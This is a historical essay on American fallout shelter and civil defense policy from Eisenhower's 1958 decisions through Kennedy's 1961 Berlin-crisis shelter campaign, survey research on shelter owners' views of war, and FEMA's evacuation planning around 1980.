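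The council decided against a nationwide program of the kind the Gaither panel wanted, and Eisenhower approved the decision on January 21. The United States would continue to put "predominant emphasis" on retaliation and air defenses. The council accepted fallout shelter in principle as part of civil defense policy, on the assumption that better air defenses and shelters together could keep casualties low enough for the nation to survive. But it required officials to promote shelters without creating "public overconfidence in shelter or a public passive defense psychology." They also had to avoid harming more important military programs, losing the allies or making the United States look preoccupied with preparing for war.

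The council did not explain what it meant by overconfidence. The discussion suggests it was concerned that people who trusted their shelters too much might stop paying for bombers and missiles. Dulles and Strauss had both asked whether the public could support a strong offense while thinking defensively. The council may instead have feared that these people would accept war more readily, as critics argued in 1961, but nobody in the discussion had said so.

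### The small program approved in March

A committee under Hoegh then worked out how the government could encourage shelters without building them for everyone. Its proposal, the National Security Council's *Measures to Carry Out the Concept of Shelter* (1958), would have cost about $130 million in the first year. The council cut it heavily on March 27.

| Measure | Proposed for the first year | Decision |
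|---|---|---|
| Research | $6.5 million | Approved |
| Prototype shelters | $18.5 million | Small ones only, up to $6 million in total |
| Sample survey of existing shelter | $2.0 million | Approved |
| Detailed studies of five cities | $12.5 million | Deferred |
| Public education | $12.5 million | Approved as an upper limit |
| Plans for a faster program later | $1.5 million | Approved |
| Shelters in new federal civilian buildings | $6.5 million | Approved |
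| Shelters in existing federal civilian buildings | $30.2 million | Deferred |
| Shelters in military facilities | $40.0 million | Deferred |

The approved items came to $35 million at most. The National Security Council issued the final version under the same title in April. It said that each property owner was obliged to provide protection on his own premises. The government would offer advice and set an example in its new buildings, with "prudence, not alarm" as the keynote.

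Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson had objected to the prototypes because he thought they would lead Congress and the public to demand a huge federal program. Nixon feared the same pressure and wanted to do only enough to satisfy public demand. Dulles opposed "massive" shelters in public buildings but liked the idea of people stocking their own basements, and he complained that nobody had ever told him what to store in his. Hoegh explained that people thought anyone who built a private shelter was eccentric.

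Eisenhower had looked into a shelter for 14 or 15 people on his own farm. The estimate was $25,000 to $30,000, and the cost per person was at least thirteen times Hoegh's $125. He said he might be able to afford it if he found a good job after leaving office, but most of his neighbors could not. He expected them to complain that only the rich had protection and to insist that the government build shelters for them too. He supported private shelters but admitted he was "baffled" about how to make a program work.

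Even the reduced program started slowly. Smith reported in July that the administration had done very little, partly for lack of money. The first estimate had been $28.5 million, apparently excluding the new federal buildings. The Budget Bureau had since approved only $11.35 million, and nobody had yet sent the request to Congress. In December the National Security Council added research and prototypes in existing federal buildings. The general policy stayed in place until Kennedy reversed it in 1961.

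### Why Eisenhower refused

According to the January decision, the cost of a shelter program was "only one, but not the determining, element." Some of the discussion supports this. Percival Brundage, the budget director, presented charts showing that shelters and the Gaither panel's most urgent measures would together produce a $19 billion deficit over five years, but said that fiscal considerations should not settle the question. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers agreed. In March Eisenhower said that money would not matter much in the end if officials knew that shelters would save millions of lives.

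Money mattered as a question of priorities. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy thought the country could afford shelters, but he and the Joint Chiefs wanted its resources to go to offensive weapons and air defense. By March cost had become more important. Maurice Stans, who had succeeded Brundage, wanted to spend no more than $25 million a year, and cost was part of the reason for the fear that prototypes would commit the government to a much larger program.

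The preference for retaliation and air defense and the belief that shelters could not save the country from a full attack seem to have mattered most. Next came the objection about the allies, which Eisenhower and Dulles had raised in November, before any department had commented on the report. Domestic politics mattered too, since McElroy thought it would take a "terrific scare" to make the public support a large program, and Nixon expected Congress to turn one into a "boondoggle."

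Fear of emboldening American leaders did not decide the matter. Nobody at either meeting argued that a president with shelters would take reckless risks. Dulles said that the country would be better off with shelters and asked how to stock his own basement, which he would hardly have done if he had thought that protection itself led to war. The condition about looking preoccupied with war preparations is closer to what critics said in 1961, but Allen and Strauss were worried that shelters would alarm Europeans. Hoegh's committee answered the warning about overconfidence in one sentence, writing that its measures were only a partial program and so could not make the public overconfident.

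## Whether the 1961 shelter campaign signaled resolve over Berlin

Eisenhower had wanted shelters promoted with "prudence, not alarm," but Kennedy promoted them on national television during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin. At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev demanded that the Western Allies leave the city and accept the division of Germany, according to the National Archives' *First "Wall" Crisis*. He threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would give it control of the roads to Berlin. Kahn thought shelters would help an American president in this kind of dispute, which is what the critics feared.

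### From the May pledge to the shelter rush

Kennedy had promised a new start on civil defense in May, before he met Khrushchev. On July 25, in *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (Kennedy, 1961), he announced that he would ask Congress for another $3.247 billion for the armed forces and $207 million for civil defense. The military money would help expand the Army from 875,000 to about a million soldiers and buy $1.8 billion worth of non-nuclear weapons and equipment. The civil defense money would pay for finding, marking and stocking fallout shelter space in existing buildings, and for better warning systems. Kennedy had also just moved most of the responsibility for civil defense to the secretary of defense.

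The campaign's immediate goal was shelter space for a quarter of the population, mostly in basements and interior corridors, according to Real Time 1960s' *President Kennedy's Civil Defense Goals Announced*. The Pentagon planned to stock the shelters with five days of austerity rations and two weeks of water.

Kennedy's spending request did not mention backyard shelters, but he promised to tell every citizen what he could do "without delay" to protect his family. Most of the excitement that followed was about home shelters. The country had only about 1,500 when Kennedy took office, according to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd*. After the speech, civil defense offices gave out 22 million copies of an Eisenhower-era booklet on how to build one. The head of a Chicago shelter company told Time that his best salesmen "are named Khrushchev and Kennedy," as *The Struggle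 to Sell Survival* recounts.

Life magazine devoted much of its September 15 issue to shelters. In a letter printed in the issue, Kennedy (1961, *How You Can Survive Fallout*) told readers that the government was surveying public buildings for space for 50 or more people, and urged them to take the magazine's advice on home shelters seriously. On October 5 he called directly on Americans to build shelters for their families.

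Few Americans built shelters. By November 19, only 19 of the 3.5 million people in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had applied for a shelter permit. Swindlers and leaking roofs discouraged some people, and a public argument over whether shelter owners could shoot neighbors who tried to get in discouraged others. A Texas hardware dealer had told reporters that he had four rifles ready to do so. The Episcopal bishop of Washington called this "utterly immoral," and other clergy joined in. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) cites an estimate of 200,000 shelters by 1965, or one for every 266 households.

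Slow official clearance delayed the government's own booklet, *Fallout Protection*, until December. It warned that there was "no panacea" and that a major attack would kill millions whatever anyone did. The booklet was more sober than the summer's publicity but did not satisfy critics. *Fallout Can Be Fun*, a January 1962 satire in the Harvard Crimson, mocked it for leaving shelter construction to states, towns and individuals.

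By then the administration was emphasizing community shelters more. In October Kennedy had asked a committee of state governors to help reach "full fallout protection" by including shelters in new public buildings. The administration also wanted to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions for shelters they built. Congress funded the surveying and stocking of existing space, but it had not approved the payments to institutions when Lyndon Johnson became president in 1963, and he did not press for them. The surviving program was therefore close to the one Kennedy had described in July, without the home shelters that had caused most of the trouble.

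### Signal, insurance or politics

The fullest account of how Washington hoped to impress Khrushchev is the secret *Report by Dean Acheson*, written by the former secretary of state who led a task force on Berlin. Acheson reasoned that American power to devastate the Soviet Union had not declined in the previous two years, so if Khrushchev had become bolder, he must have doubted that the United States would fight. Acheson concluded that Khrushchev would not believe threats, and that the United States had to prepare for war in earnest and let him see it.

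Shelters fit this reasoning, because a government that prepares its people for nuclear war looks more willing to risk one. Yet Acheson mentioned them only once, in a list of steps to prepare for general nuclear war that included "possibly construction of fall-out shelters." He gave far more space to reserves, divisions in Europe, ammunition, naval blockades and trade sanctions. He also believed that the Soviets still regretted the increase in defense spending that followed the Korean War, and that another large increase would deter them. The CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) summarizes what he told the National Security Council on June 29. The summary includes partial mobilization and stronger American divisions in Germany, but not shelters.

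Even Acheson saw impressing Moscow as only one purpose of the preparations. He wanted them to be solid enough "to preserve this nation" if war came, and he warned that a hasty decision made amid panic could greatly increase the cost. Kennedy likewise told the television audience that not telling citizens where to go if bombs fell would be "a failure of responsibility," and he called shelters a kind of insurance. According to American Heritage, he had also called them insurance before the Berlin crisis.

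The timetable also suggests that the shelter program was meant as insurance. In September Kennedy expected the survey of public buildings to take another year and a half, but Khrushchev's deadline was less than four months away. A program meant mainly to impress Khrushchev would have needed visible results by December. Two years later, when there was no Berlin deadline, the Department of Defense (1963) was still justifying shelters as a way to limit damage and help the country recover.

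According to an official history in the Clements Papers, the Berlin crisis moved Kennedy to seek fallout shelter for the entire population. That doesn't show that the program was a signal, since a government that thinks war has become more likely has more reason to protect its people. But some officials described shelters as a display of resolve. Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense in charge of civil defense, said that building them gave Americans an opportunity "to demonstrate their will to face up to thermonuclear war."

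Domestic politics may also have played a part. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York and a possible opponent in the next election, had campaigned for home shelters for years, and Kennedy may have wanted to avoid looking careless beside him. In his December *Letter to Governor Rockefeller on Civil Defense* (1961), Kennedy thanked him for helping to shape the program. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and supporting shelters was politically risky. In 1960, after heavy criticism, Rockefeller had withdrawn a plan to make them compulsory.

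Insurance is the best supported of the three motives. Kennedy put civil defense in a speech plainly addressed to Moscow as well as to Americans, so he presumably didn't mind if Khrushchev noticed it. But civil defense made up only 6 percent of the new money he asked for.

### How Moscow may have read it

It is much harder to say what Soviet leaders made of the campaign. Khrushchev had announced an increase in the Soviet military budget before Kennedy's July 25 speech, so that was not a reaction to the shelters. On August 13 the East Germans closed the border in Berlin, and at the end of the month Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. Neither step shows that the shelters alarmed him or that he ignored them. Kennedy's speech had also announced more soldiers, larger draft calls and a delay in retiring bombers, and only records of Soviet deliberations could separate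 the effect of the shelters from that of everything else. Malinovsky's remark about "coffins" came months later and was meant for the public.

Shelters hardly figure in American records of how officials tried to signal resolve to Moscow, which they did mainly through troops and nuclear forces. Four days after the border closed, Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed a protest by the three Western heads of government and more troops for the West Berlin garrison. Kennedy settled on a battle group of 1,500 to 1,800 men, according to the CIA's *Steering Group Meeting, August 17, 1961* (1961). That autumn, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's.

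The campaign would also have been a poor signal by Acheson's standard, which was that preparations must be real because "the phoney is easily recognized." Anyone in Moscow who followed the American press that autumn could read that the president had asked people to build shelters and that they had not. The public shelter space was real but unfinished. The Soviets could still have taken the program as an early sign of what the United States intended to do over several years, but they would have learned little from it about whether Kennedy would fight over Berlin in 1961.

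### Frightening the home audience

Acheson advised the government neither to hide its preparations nor to dramatize them. He wrote that dramatizing them would suggest to the Soviets that the preparations were for show, and would frighten "our own people, our friends, and neutrals."

The second danger matters because an adversary watches the public as well as the president. A threat to fight for Berlin is believable only if Americans would accept the risk of carrying it out. When a president urges families to prepare for fallout, he shows Moscow that he takes that risk seriously, but he may also lead the families to decide that Berlin is not worth it. If Khrushchev sees this happening, he has a reason to wait for public pressure to force a settlement, which weakens the threat. John Foster Dulles had worried in 1958 that a shelter program could have this effect on the public.

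Sending a battle group to Berlin avoids much of this problem. It endangers soldiers and costs money, but it doesn't require every household to plan for an attack. Pittman's idea that shelters demonstrated will made the problem worse, because it encouraged people to judge American will by the number of shelters. Few Americans built one, and Moscow could take that as a sign of weak will, even if the real reasons were cost, wet ground or embarrassment in front of the neighbors.

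Public fear can also make a threat more believable. A president who holds his position although voters are frightened shows that he will accept political damage to keep it. Khrushchev would hardly have worried about a warning that alarmed no one in the United States. Whether fear strengthens or weakens a threat depends on what frightened people ask their government to do.

Kennedy's speech frightened people. James Reston of the New York Times wrote that it had scared "the daylights out of" them, and a woman on the West Coast told an interviewer that she wanted neither a war nor a shelter but didn't see what else to do. She sounds more resigned than defiant, but she did not suggest giving up Berlin.

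Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who wrote that Kennedy wished he had never said the things that stirred up the excitement and wanted to calm it as quickly as possible. According to the magazine, the bitterness over armed shelter owners took Kennedy aback. He seems to have expected people to prepare calmly, which is further evidence against a plan to use public alarm as a signal. However, Schlesinger was a loyal aide writing after the campaign had become an embarrassment.

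### Kennedy's question about time in shelters

On July 20, five days before the speech, Kennedy attended a briefing on the results of a possible nuclear war. Colonel Howard Burris, Vice President Johnson's military aide, wrote a memorandum about it, which The American Prospect published after its declassification in 1993. The study assumed a surprise attack in late 1963 after a period of heightened tension. Kennedy asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters after an attack, and a member of the group estimated two weeks, with qualifications.

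The American Prospect's article infers that the surprise attack was to be an American one. It argues that flimsy home shelters would have been absurd against a Soviet attack but could have protected Americans from fallout drifting back from an American strike on the Soviet Union. On this reading, the shelter program was part of the preparations for a first strike, as some critics suspected in 1961.

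The memorandum does not identify the attacker, and one of Kennedy's other questions suggests that the briefing was not about an American surprise attack. He asked whether anyone had ever assessed how much damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He would have had little reason to ask this if he had just heard a study of such an attack. A president who had been told about a Soviet attack might well have asked both questions. The shelters also had a more ordinary use, which was to protect people from the fallout that officials had long expected from Soviet attacks on American bases. Kennedy had promised a new start on civil defense two months before the briefing.

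The article concludes that Kennedy was determined never to let a first strike become American policy. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled him saying to Rusk as they left a briefing that summer, "And we call ourselves the human race." The memoirs differ on when he said it, but in each he was appalled by what he heard. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the estimate of two weeks in a shelter made nuclear war seem more acceptable to him.

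### Kaysen's first-strike study

Some officials did plan for an American first strike during the Berlin crisis. On September 5 Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy, sent General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, a study titled *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. Kaysen (1961) objected that the existing war plan was an all-purpose strike that would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population if the full force attacked. He doubted that a president would order such a strike if East German or Soviet troops turned back three Western divisions on the way to Berlin.

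Kaysen sketched a much smaller attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites:

1. Staff planners would reduce the essential targets to 88 aiming points.
2. About 55 bombers would enter Soviet airspace at low altitude, spread out to avoid detection. He assumed that a quarter would fail on the way, which would leave 41 to reach their first targets.
3. They would drop their bombs on those targets within 15 minutes of one another. Other aircraft would follow to hit targets that the first wave had missed.
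4. Washington would tell Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets and would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

Kaysen thought the first raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, probably not much more than 500,000. He was less sure about American losses, because some Soviet weapons might survive. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people, since a handful of large weapons could practically wipe out New York and Chicago.

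He listed civil defense last among five things that would affect the American toll. He expected the United States to have "at best, an improvised shelter program" in the near future, but thought even improvised shelters could sharply reduce deaths from fallout if people used them sensibly.

Kaysen made two recommendations, one on how a false alarm would affect the bombers and the other on preparing alternatives to the existing plan. He did not ask for more civil defense, and the country's lack of it did not make him hold back. He expected civil defense measures to begin after the bombs had fallen on the Soviet Union. A surprise attack leaves little choice about this, because sending Americans into shelters beforehand would warn Moscow. Waskow, by contrast, had expected an evacuation before the attack.

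More fallout shelters might not have changed the calculation much, since Kaysen mainly worried about direct hits on New York and Chicago, which fallout shelters would not have protected against. Nobody could have built enough blast shelters there in time for the Berlin crisis.

Kennedy was cautious over Berlin that summer. The CIA's *Berlin* (1961), a list of urgent decisions from July 21, includes a quiet approach to the Soviet leadership and whether to let East German officials stamp Western travel papers. Rusk was ready to accept the stamping. The day after the border closed, Bundy told Kennedy that the Communists had always had the power to close it and were bound to do so sooner or later (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, 1961).

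None of this is a strong test of whether protection emboldens leaders, because the public shelters barely existed in August and few leaders seem to have had much faith in home shelters. The postmaster general was the only cabinet member who had one, although military engineers built shelters for Kennedy near his vacation homes.

### Civil defense in the Cuban missile crisis

On October 23, 1962, the day after he announced a naval quarantine of Cuba, Kennedy came closest to linking civil defense with a decision to attack. He told his advisers that the most likely problem in the next ten days would come if the United States decided to invade Cuba, because the Soviets might fire some of the missiles based there. The transcript, *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, records him asking whether the government could evacuate the cities within range before the invasion.

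Pittman told him that evacuating the cities might make sense if there was no nuclear response, but that if there was fallout, people would find little or no protection in the countryside. About 92 million people lived within range of the missiles. The government had found shelter space for 40 million of them, and officials were still stocking it. The program begun in 1961 had put the food and water in city buildings, so anyone who fled the blast would also be leaving the shelters.

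Kennedy kept asking what officials could do with five to seven days' notice. He said he had in mind perhaps 10 or 15 missiles, not an all-out exchange. CIA director John McCone noted in the agency's *Executive Committee Meeting on 23 Oct. 1962 6:00 PM* (1962) that the president seemed particularly concerned about an American attack that brought four or five missiles in return. McCone's summary of the rest of the discussion says that many arrangements could be made "without too much publicity," which suggests that officials did not want another public alarm.

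The poor state of the shelters may have restrained Kennedy. He had just learned from Pittman that an invasion could expose tens of millions of people whom the government could neither shelter nor usefully move. But he had already chosen the quarantine, so this cannot explain that decision. He also did not rule out an invasion after hearing it. According to the official record at the JFK Library, he asked Pittman for a civil defense plan for the southeastern states to cover the period of a possible invasion, and expected to review it the next day.

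Kennedy's questions support part of the critics' argument, because they show a president considering an attack and asking how to protect civilians from its consequences. A good answer might have made it easier for him to order an invasion. But even one missile hitting a city would have killed many people whom fallout shelters could not save, and Kennedy was already asking about as few as four or five missiles.

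## Whether shelters made citizens readier to accept war

The Boston professors had warned that a false sense of security would make citizens accept more dangerous policies. Social scientists had a chance to test this, because the federal Office of Civil Defense was paying them to interview thousands of Americans about shelters. But the office mostly wanted to know whether the public liked its program. People can like shelters without expecting a war or being more willing to risk one, and they can expect a war and want a shelter without ever building one.

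### Wide approval and little knowledge

The University of Pittsburgh sociologist Jiri Nehnevajsa reviewed 16 years of surveys in *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context* (1966), a report on 1,497 interviews from early that year. Throughout the period, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans favored civil defense, and about a tenth opposed it. Those shares hardly changed during the Korean War or the Berlin and Cuban crises, or when the federal government switched from evacuation to family shelters and then to public ones.

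Many people approved of a program they knew little about. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) draws on a national sample of 1,434 people from the summer of 1963. Ninety percent wanted the government to mark and stock shelter spaces, but more than half knew of nothing done for civil defense in their community. The median guess at federal civil defense spending was $4.64 a person, or about $869 million a year, almost three times what the administration was asking Congress for. Respondents generally thought the country should spend more.

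Levine and Modell interviewed people in nine northeastern towns early in 1963 and found less enthusiasm for shelters. About six in ten of those with an opinion favored them. In one set of questions, 57 percent wanted public shelters in their own town, and three-quarters did if the state or federal government paid. But people wanted hospitals and schools first, and only three respondents mentioned shelters when asked about local problems.

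Nehnevajsa found that approval of shelters was just as strong among people who fervently wanted disarmament. It should have been weaker among them if it reflected a taste for confrontation, so the high approval figures aren't evidence of militancy. This doesn't prove that shelters left people's opinions about war unchanged.

The approval figures may be somewhat inflated. The office that ran the shelter program paid for all three studies. Levine and Modell also found especially strong support for shelters among "conforming and acquiescent" respondents, some of whom may have just been agreeing with the interviewer.

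In a later telephone survey, Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, asked 1,595 people whether they accepted some common arguments against civil defense. Eighty-four percent rejected the idea that it could provoke a nuclear war, either by making Americans complacent or by alarming the enemy. A habit of agreeing does not explain this result, because it would have lowered the figure. But the question measured what people believed about complacency, and someone whom shelters had made complacent might well not have noticed.

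| Survey | People interviewed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Modell, early 1963 | 1,828 in nine towns | Approval, expectation of war, building, views on armed force |
| Nehnevajsa and colleagues, mid-1963 | 1,434 nationwide | Approval, building, expected outcomes of the Cold War |
| Nehnevajsa, 1966 | 1,497 nationwide | Approval, expected and desired outcomes of the Cold War |
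| Nehnevajsa, 1987 | 1,595 nationwide | Approval, expectation of war, when to use nuclear weapons |

The 1987 survey also came closest to measuring a national sample's willingness to risk war. About 87 percent believed that nobody could win a nuclear war. Most found the use of nuclear weapons acceptable only if the enemy attacked the United States first, yet they did not support yielding to nuclear blackmail. The government was then spending 56 cents a person on civil defense, so the public was unwilling to give in to threats even with almost no protection. The survey can't show whether good shelters would have made the same people more willing to use nuclear weapons first.

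### What shelter owners thought about force

Very few Americans owned a shelter. A 1962 survey that Gizmodo later described found that 1.4 percent of the population did, and Nehnevajsa and colleagues found 2.2 percent in 1963. The owners in the 1963 sample tended to be young, well educated and well off, and to vote Republican, but there were only about 32 of them, too few to support firm conclusions.

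Levine and Modell found more owners by searching the files of local building inspectors. They interviewed people in 76 homes whose owners said they had a shelter, along with many of the neighbors. Some shelters were just a designated part of the house. Only half of the shelters met the government's structural standards. Thirteen had ventilators and eight had radiation detectors. Most owners were at least somewhat confident that their shelters would protect them, but few were very confident.

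Shelter owners in the nine towns tended to see armed force as a valid instrument of national policy, while people without shelters tended to see it as an evil to be banished from international affairs. Owners also disliked the idea of moving money from weapons to medical research. But a science magazine's April 1963 headline, *Shelter Owners Pro-War*, was only partly accurate. Owners did not favor a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union, though they opposed promising never to launch one because they thought the promise would give up useful leverage. They also supported a strong world organization as much as anyone else did, if it could guarantee limits on the use of force.

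People with these views wanted the United States to have more options, much as Kahn did, so "pro-war" is the wrong word for them. Still, shelter owners and non-owners differed in the direction the critics expected, and they differed in their views on force itself, which most of the surveys did not cover.

### Why the comparison cannot show what shelters do

Shelter owners could have been more willing than other people to accept armed force before they built their shelters. Suppose a town has 1,000 families, of whom 400 accept armed force as an instrument of policy and 600 do not. If 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second build shelters, 20 of the 26 owners will accept force. A researcher who arrives a year later will find that 77 percent of owners accept it, compared with 39 percent of other families, even though no one has changed their mind.

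In real life the two groups also differed in income, education and knowledge of world affairs. Statistical adjustment can help with differences that researchers measured, but it can't remove a difference in outlook that led one family to build a shelter while its equally prosperous neighbor did nothing. In 1963, Paul Ekman and colleagues published a study in the journal Science that compared shelter builders with peace activists, a sharper contrast. The same problem is worse there, because both groups had already decided how to respond to the danger of war.

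Some evidence suggests that fear of war led people to want shelters. In the nine towns, about one non-owner in five had thought seriously about building one. Those who still planned to build, 8 percent of the sample, were more worried about war and thought it more likely than the 11 percent who had given up the idea. Those who had given up gave the easing of world tensions as a reason about as often as the cost. Levine and Modell relied on people's memories of their reasoning, but it is hard to see why easing tensions would come up so often if shelters were shaping people's opinions about war.

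They also asked for people's general opinion of shelters before and after a series of questions about nuclear war in the same interview, and opinions became more favorable. This was a small before-and-after measurement of how thinking about war affected approval of shelters, whereas the critics had claimed that shelters made people readier to accept war. No comparison group answered the shelter question twice without the war questions in between, so some people may simply have warmed to the subject.

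### People who had not chosen a shelter

A neighbor's shelter is a better test of how shelters affect attitudes than one's own, because the neighbor made the decision to build it. Levine and Modell sorted the interviews by how many blocks each household lived from a shelter. People who lived closer were more likely to know about it, but almost all were indifferent to it and thought no worse of the builder. Less well-off neighbors tended to say that shelters were undesirable while admitting that they would work, which Levine and Modell attributed to resentment at an expensive purchase. The interviews showed no sign of the breakdown in neighborly feeling that some had predicted in 1961. Most owners planned to let in as many neighbors as they could, and few endorsed keeping people out by force.

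These comparisons dealt with opinions about shelters and their builders. Levine and Modell did not use them to test whether people living near a shelter became readier to accept war. Their choice of towns offered another chance to test this. They paired Greenwich, Connecticut, which had a community shelter, with neighboring Stamford, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania, which also had one, with York. But in their summary they used the nine towns to explain support for shelters, which they traced mainly to social class.

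Solomon (1963), a psychologist and executive secretary of an American Psychological Association committee on international affairs, gave Congress a different warning when he testified in June 1963 on a bill to build public shelters. He said research suggested that merely taking part in a shelter program might make people more likely to believe that war was imminent. He also described public opinion as united against shelters, which is very hard to reconcile with the surveys from the same year. Even if shelter programs did make people expect war, a person who expects war may want the government to negotiate, or may want it to attack first.

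Trends in public opinion don't help much either. Mueller, in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, analyzed answers to some 200 poll questions since 1944 about whether people expected a world war, and found that expectations rose and fell with Cold War events. Kennedy's shelter campaign came during the Berlin crisis, so a rise in expectations in 1961 could be due to the crisis, the campaign or both. The Pittsburgh surveys show little change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was. An index of their answers stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 in six surveys over 24 years, but the series started around 1963, after the excitement had died down.

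The shelter program may also have made the public less tolerant of nuclear policy. In *Unintended Protection Factor*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Heibel (2023) argues that government booklets and seminars on shelters taught Americans about fallout, and that many then turned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This is plausible, since people who had learned to fear fallout from Soviet bombs might also worry about fallout from tests in Nevada. But Heibel relies on government records and newspapers from the Chicago area, which cannot show how much of the opposition came from the booklets and how much from the tests themselves. People who opposed the tests may also still have been willing to risk war.

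### Experiments on fear and missile defense

Random assignment would solve the problem of people choosing their own shelters. Wahrman (1963), in *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals on Attitudes*, ran an experiment on attitudes toward community shelters. Ninety-six people listened to recordings designed to produce either high or low fear, and Wahrman measured their attitudes immediately and again later. The experiment can show how to persuade people to support shelters, but not how having shelters affects them.

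To test the critics' claim, a researcher could tell a random half of survey respondents that shelters would save most Americans and the other half that they would save few, then ask everyone whether to risk war over Berlin. If the first group were more willing, that would be good evidence for the claim, at least as far as hypothetical answers go. The same design would work for missile defense, with a question about supporting a military strike. None of the surveys discussed here used this design.

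Israel offers a more realistic setting because people there have lived under a working missile defense. Lahav, Shahrabani and Benzion (2019) surveyed Israelis in July 2014, during a military operation in Gaza in which the new Iron Dome system was intercepting missiles. They examined how attitudes toward Iron Dome related to emotions, perceptions of risk and whether people obeyed safety instructions during attacks. Someone who trusts the interceptors might not take cover, which would be a case of risk compensation, or riskier behavior that offsets some of the benefit of a safety measure. But deciding whether to take cover after fighting has begun is different from supporting the start or continuation of a war. People who trust Iron Dome may also differ from those who don't in many other ways.

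Another difficulty for an American experiment is that many people assume they are already protected. In the nine towns in 1963, 71 percent believed the United States could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack. Most either had no particular means in mind or mentioned existing defenses. Moore found in *Public Supports Concept of Missile Defense*, a 2001 Gallup report, that most Americans did not know the country still had no missile defense system.

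The critics were therefore right that many people can believe in protection that does not exist. But the 1963 respondents did not get that belief from shelters, and Levine and Modell thought it came mainly from faith in deterrence. If such confidence makes people readier to accept war, it would have done so even without a shelter program. Adding shelters might have changed little, or it might have made the problem worse.

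### Why so many approved and so few built

Far more people approved of shelters than built them. In the 1962 survey, according to Neatorama's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* (2018), 52 percent agreed that parents had a duty to protect their children by building a fallout shelter. Only 7 percent thought that building one was cowardly, and 79 percent expected law and order to return some time after an attack. Yet hardly any of the parents who accepted this duty built a shelter. In June 1968, another Pittsburgh survey, *Public's perception of local civilian defense efforts and facilities*, similarly found that people supported the government's basic goal but had not taken the steps it wanted them to take.

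Lack of money and space explains part of this. More than half the people in the nine towns told Levine and Modell they definitely or probably would build a shelter if they had the means. Many lived in apartments or rented their homes. But people can easily say yes to a hypothetical purchase, and the government had tried to lower the cost by offering loans. A quarter of the shelters in the study had cost less than $100. Levine and Modell concluded that few families thought the need urgent enough to take the money from something else, and that most people thought the government should pay.

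Nehnevajsa blamed the failure of the home shelter program on the amount of work it required. A family had to find information, judge it, make a plan, arrange the money and hire a builder. People cooperated much more readily when the task was simple, such as filling in a government questionnaire about their basement. On this view, the program's failure is weak evidence of whether people opposed it.

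*The Struggle to Sell Survival* gives more weight to distrust. The number of approved regional distributors rose from 51 to 351 in the second half of 1961, while thousands of other firms started selling shelters with little or no supervision. A swimming pool company in Las Vegas turned one of its designs upside down and called it a shelter. About 600 shelter companies went bankrupt over the next two years. Customers often accused the salesmen of profiteering and warmongering, and one man wrote to the Office of Civil Defense to ask why he would want to buy "a tomb for the wife and kid." People who wrote such letters were probably angrier than most. Only a third of the townspeople who had never seriously considered building a shelter gave opposition to the program as their reason.

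Support for shelters was strongest among poorer and less educated Americans, who were the least able to build them, and weaker among those who knew more about nuclear matters. The people who built shelters were mostly prosperous, educated and well informed. Strong support for shelters in an opinion poll is therefore weak evidence of shelter owners' outlook.

All these explanations make it unlikely that many citizens had come to accept war because they were counting on shelters. Anyone relying on one to survive would have had a strong reason to make sure it existed and had a ventilator. But this evidence is limited, because people can vaguely believe they are protected without acting on that belief, and it might still affect how they vote. A citizen who considers war unlikely might support a tough policy without hurrying to build a shelter.

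Shelter owners alone could not have moved national opinion much. If 2.2 percent of Americans had a shelter, and all of them had switched from opposing a risky policy to supporting it, support would have risen by about two percentage points. The critics' argument therefore has to apply mainly to people without their own shelters. In 1963 Nehnevajsa and colleagues found that another 24.9 percent of the public felt they had some protection, usually from an improvised space at home or a community shelter. That group is large enough to matter politically. The researchers reported its age, income and social status, but testing the critics' claim would also require data on whether these people were readier than others to risk war.

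## Why local governments refused to plan for evacuation in the 1980s

Most Americans told pollsters that they approved of civil defense, but few ever had to act on that opinion. City and county governments had to act around 1980, when federal officials asked them to help plan the evacuation of their residents before a nuclear war. Most cooperated, at least on paper, but a few dozen refused.

### How crisis relocation would work

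The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which President Carter set up in 1979 to combine emergency programs from five agencies, asked local governments to plan for evacuation. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed FEMA's plans in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984). FEMA had identified about 400 "risk areas" around missile fields, bomber bases, submarine ports, cities and important industrial sites. About 145 million people, roughly two-thirds of the population, lived in them. In a crisis, the president and the state governors would tell these people to leave for "host areas" in the surrounding countryside.

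FEMA assumed that residents would have three to seven days to evacuate. It considered a surprise attack very unlikely because the Soviets would want to evacuate their own cities first, which would take at least a week and would warn Washington.

Planners were to write an initial plan for how people would travel and who would take them in, then an enhanced plan for police, food deliveries and essential industries in the weeks that followed. FEMA and the states decided that 3,135 local jurisdictions needed initial plans, and FEMA paid about 200 planners, most of them state employees, to write them.

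President Reagan confirmed this approach in a secret directive, *US Civil Defense Policy*, on February 25, 1982. The goal was to be able to save about 80 percent of the population by the end of 1989, twice the share that FEMA expected to survive with existing preparations. This assumed that Americans would have had warning and dispersed before an attack, and that the Soviets would aim mainly at military and industrial targets.

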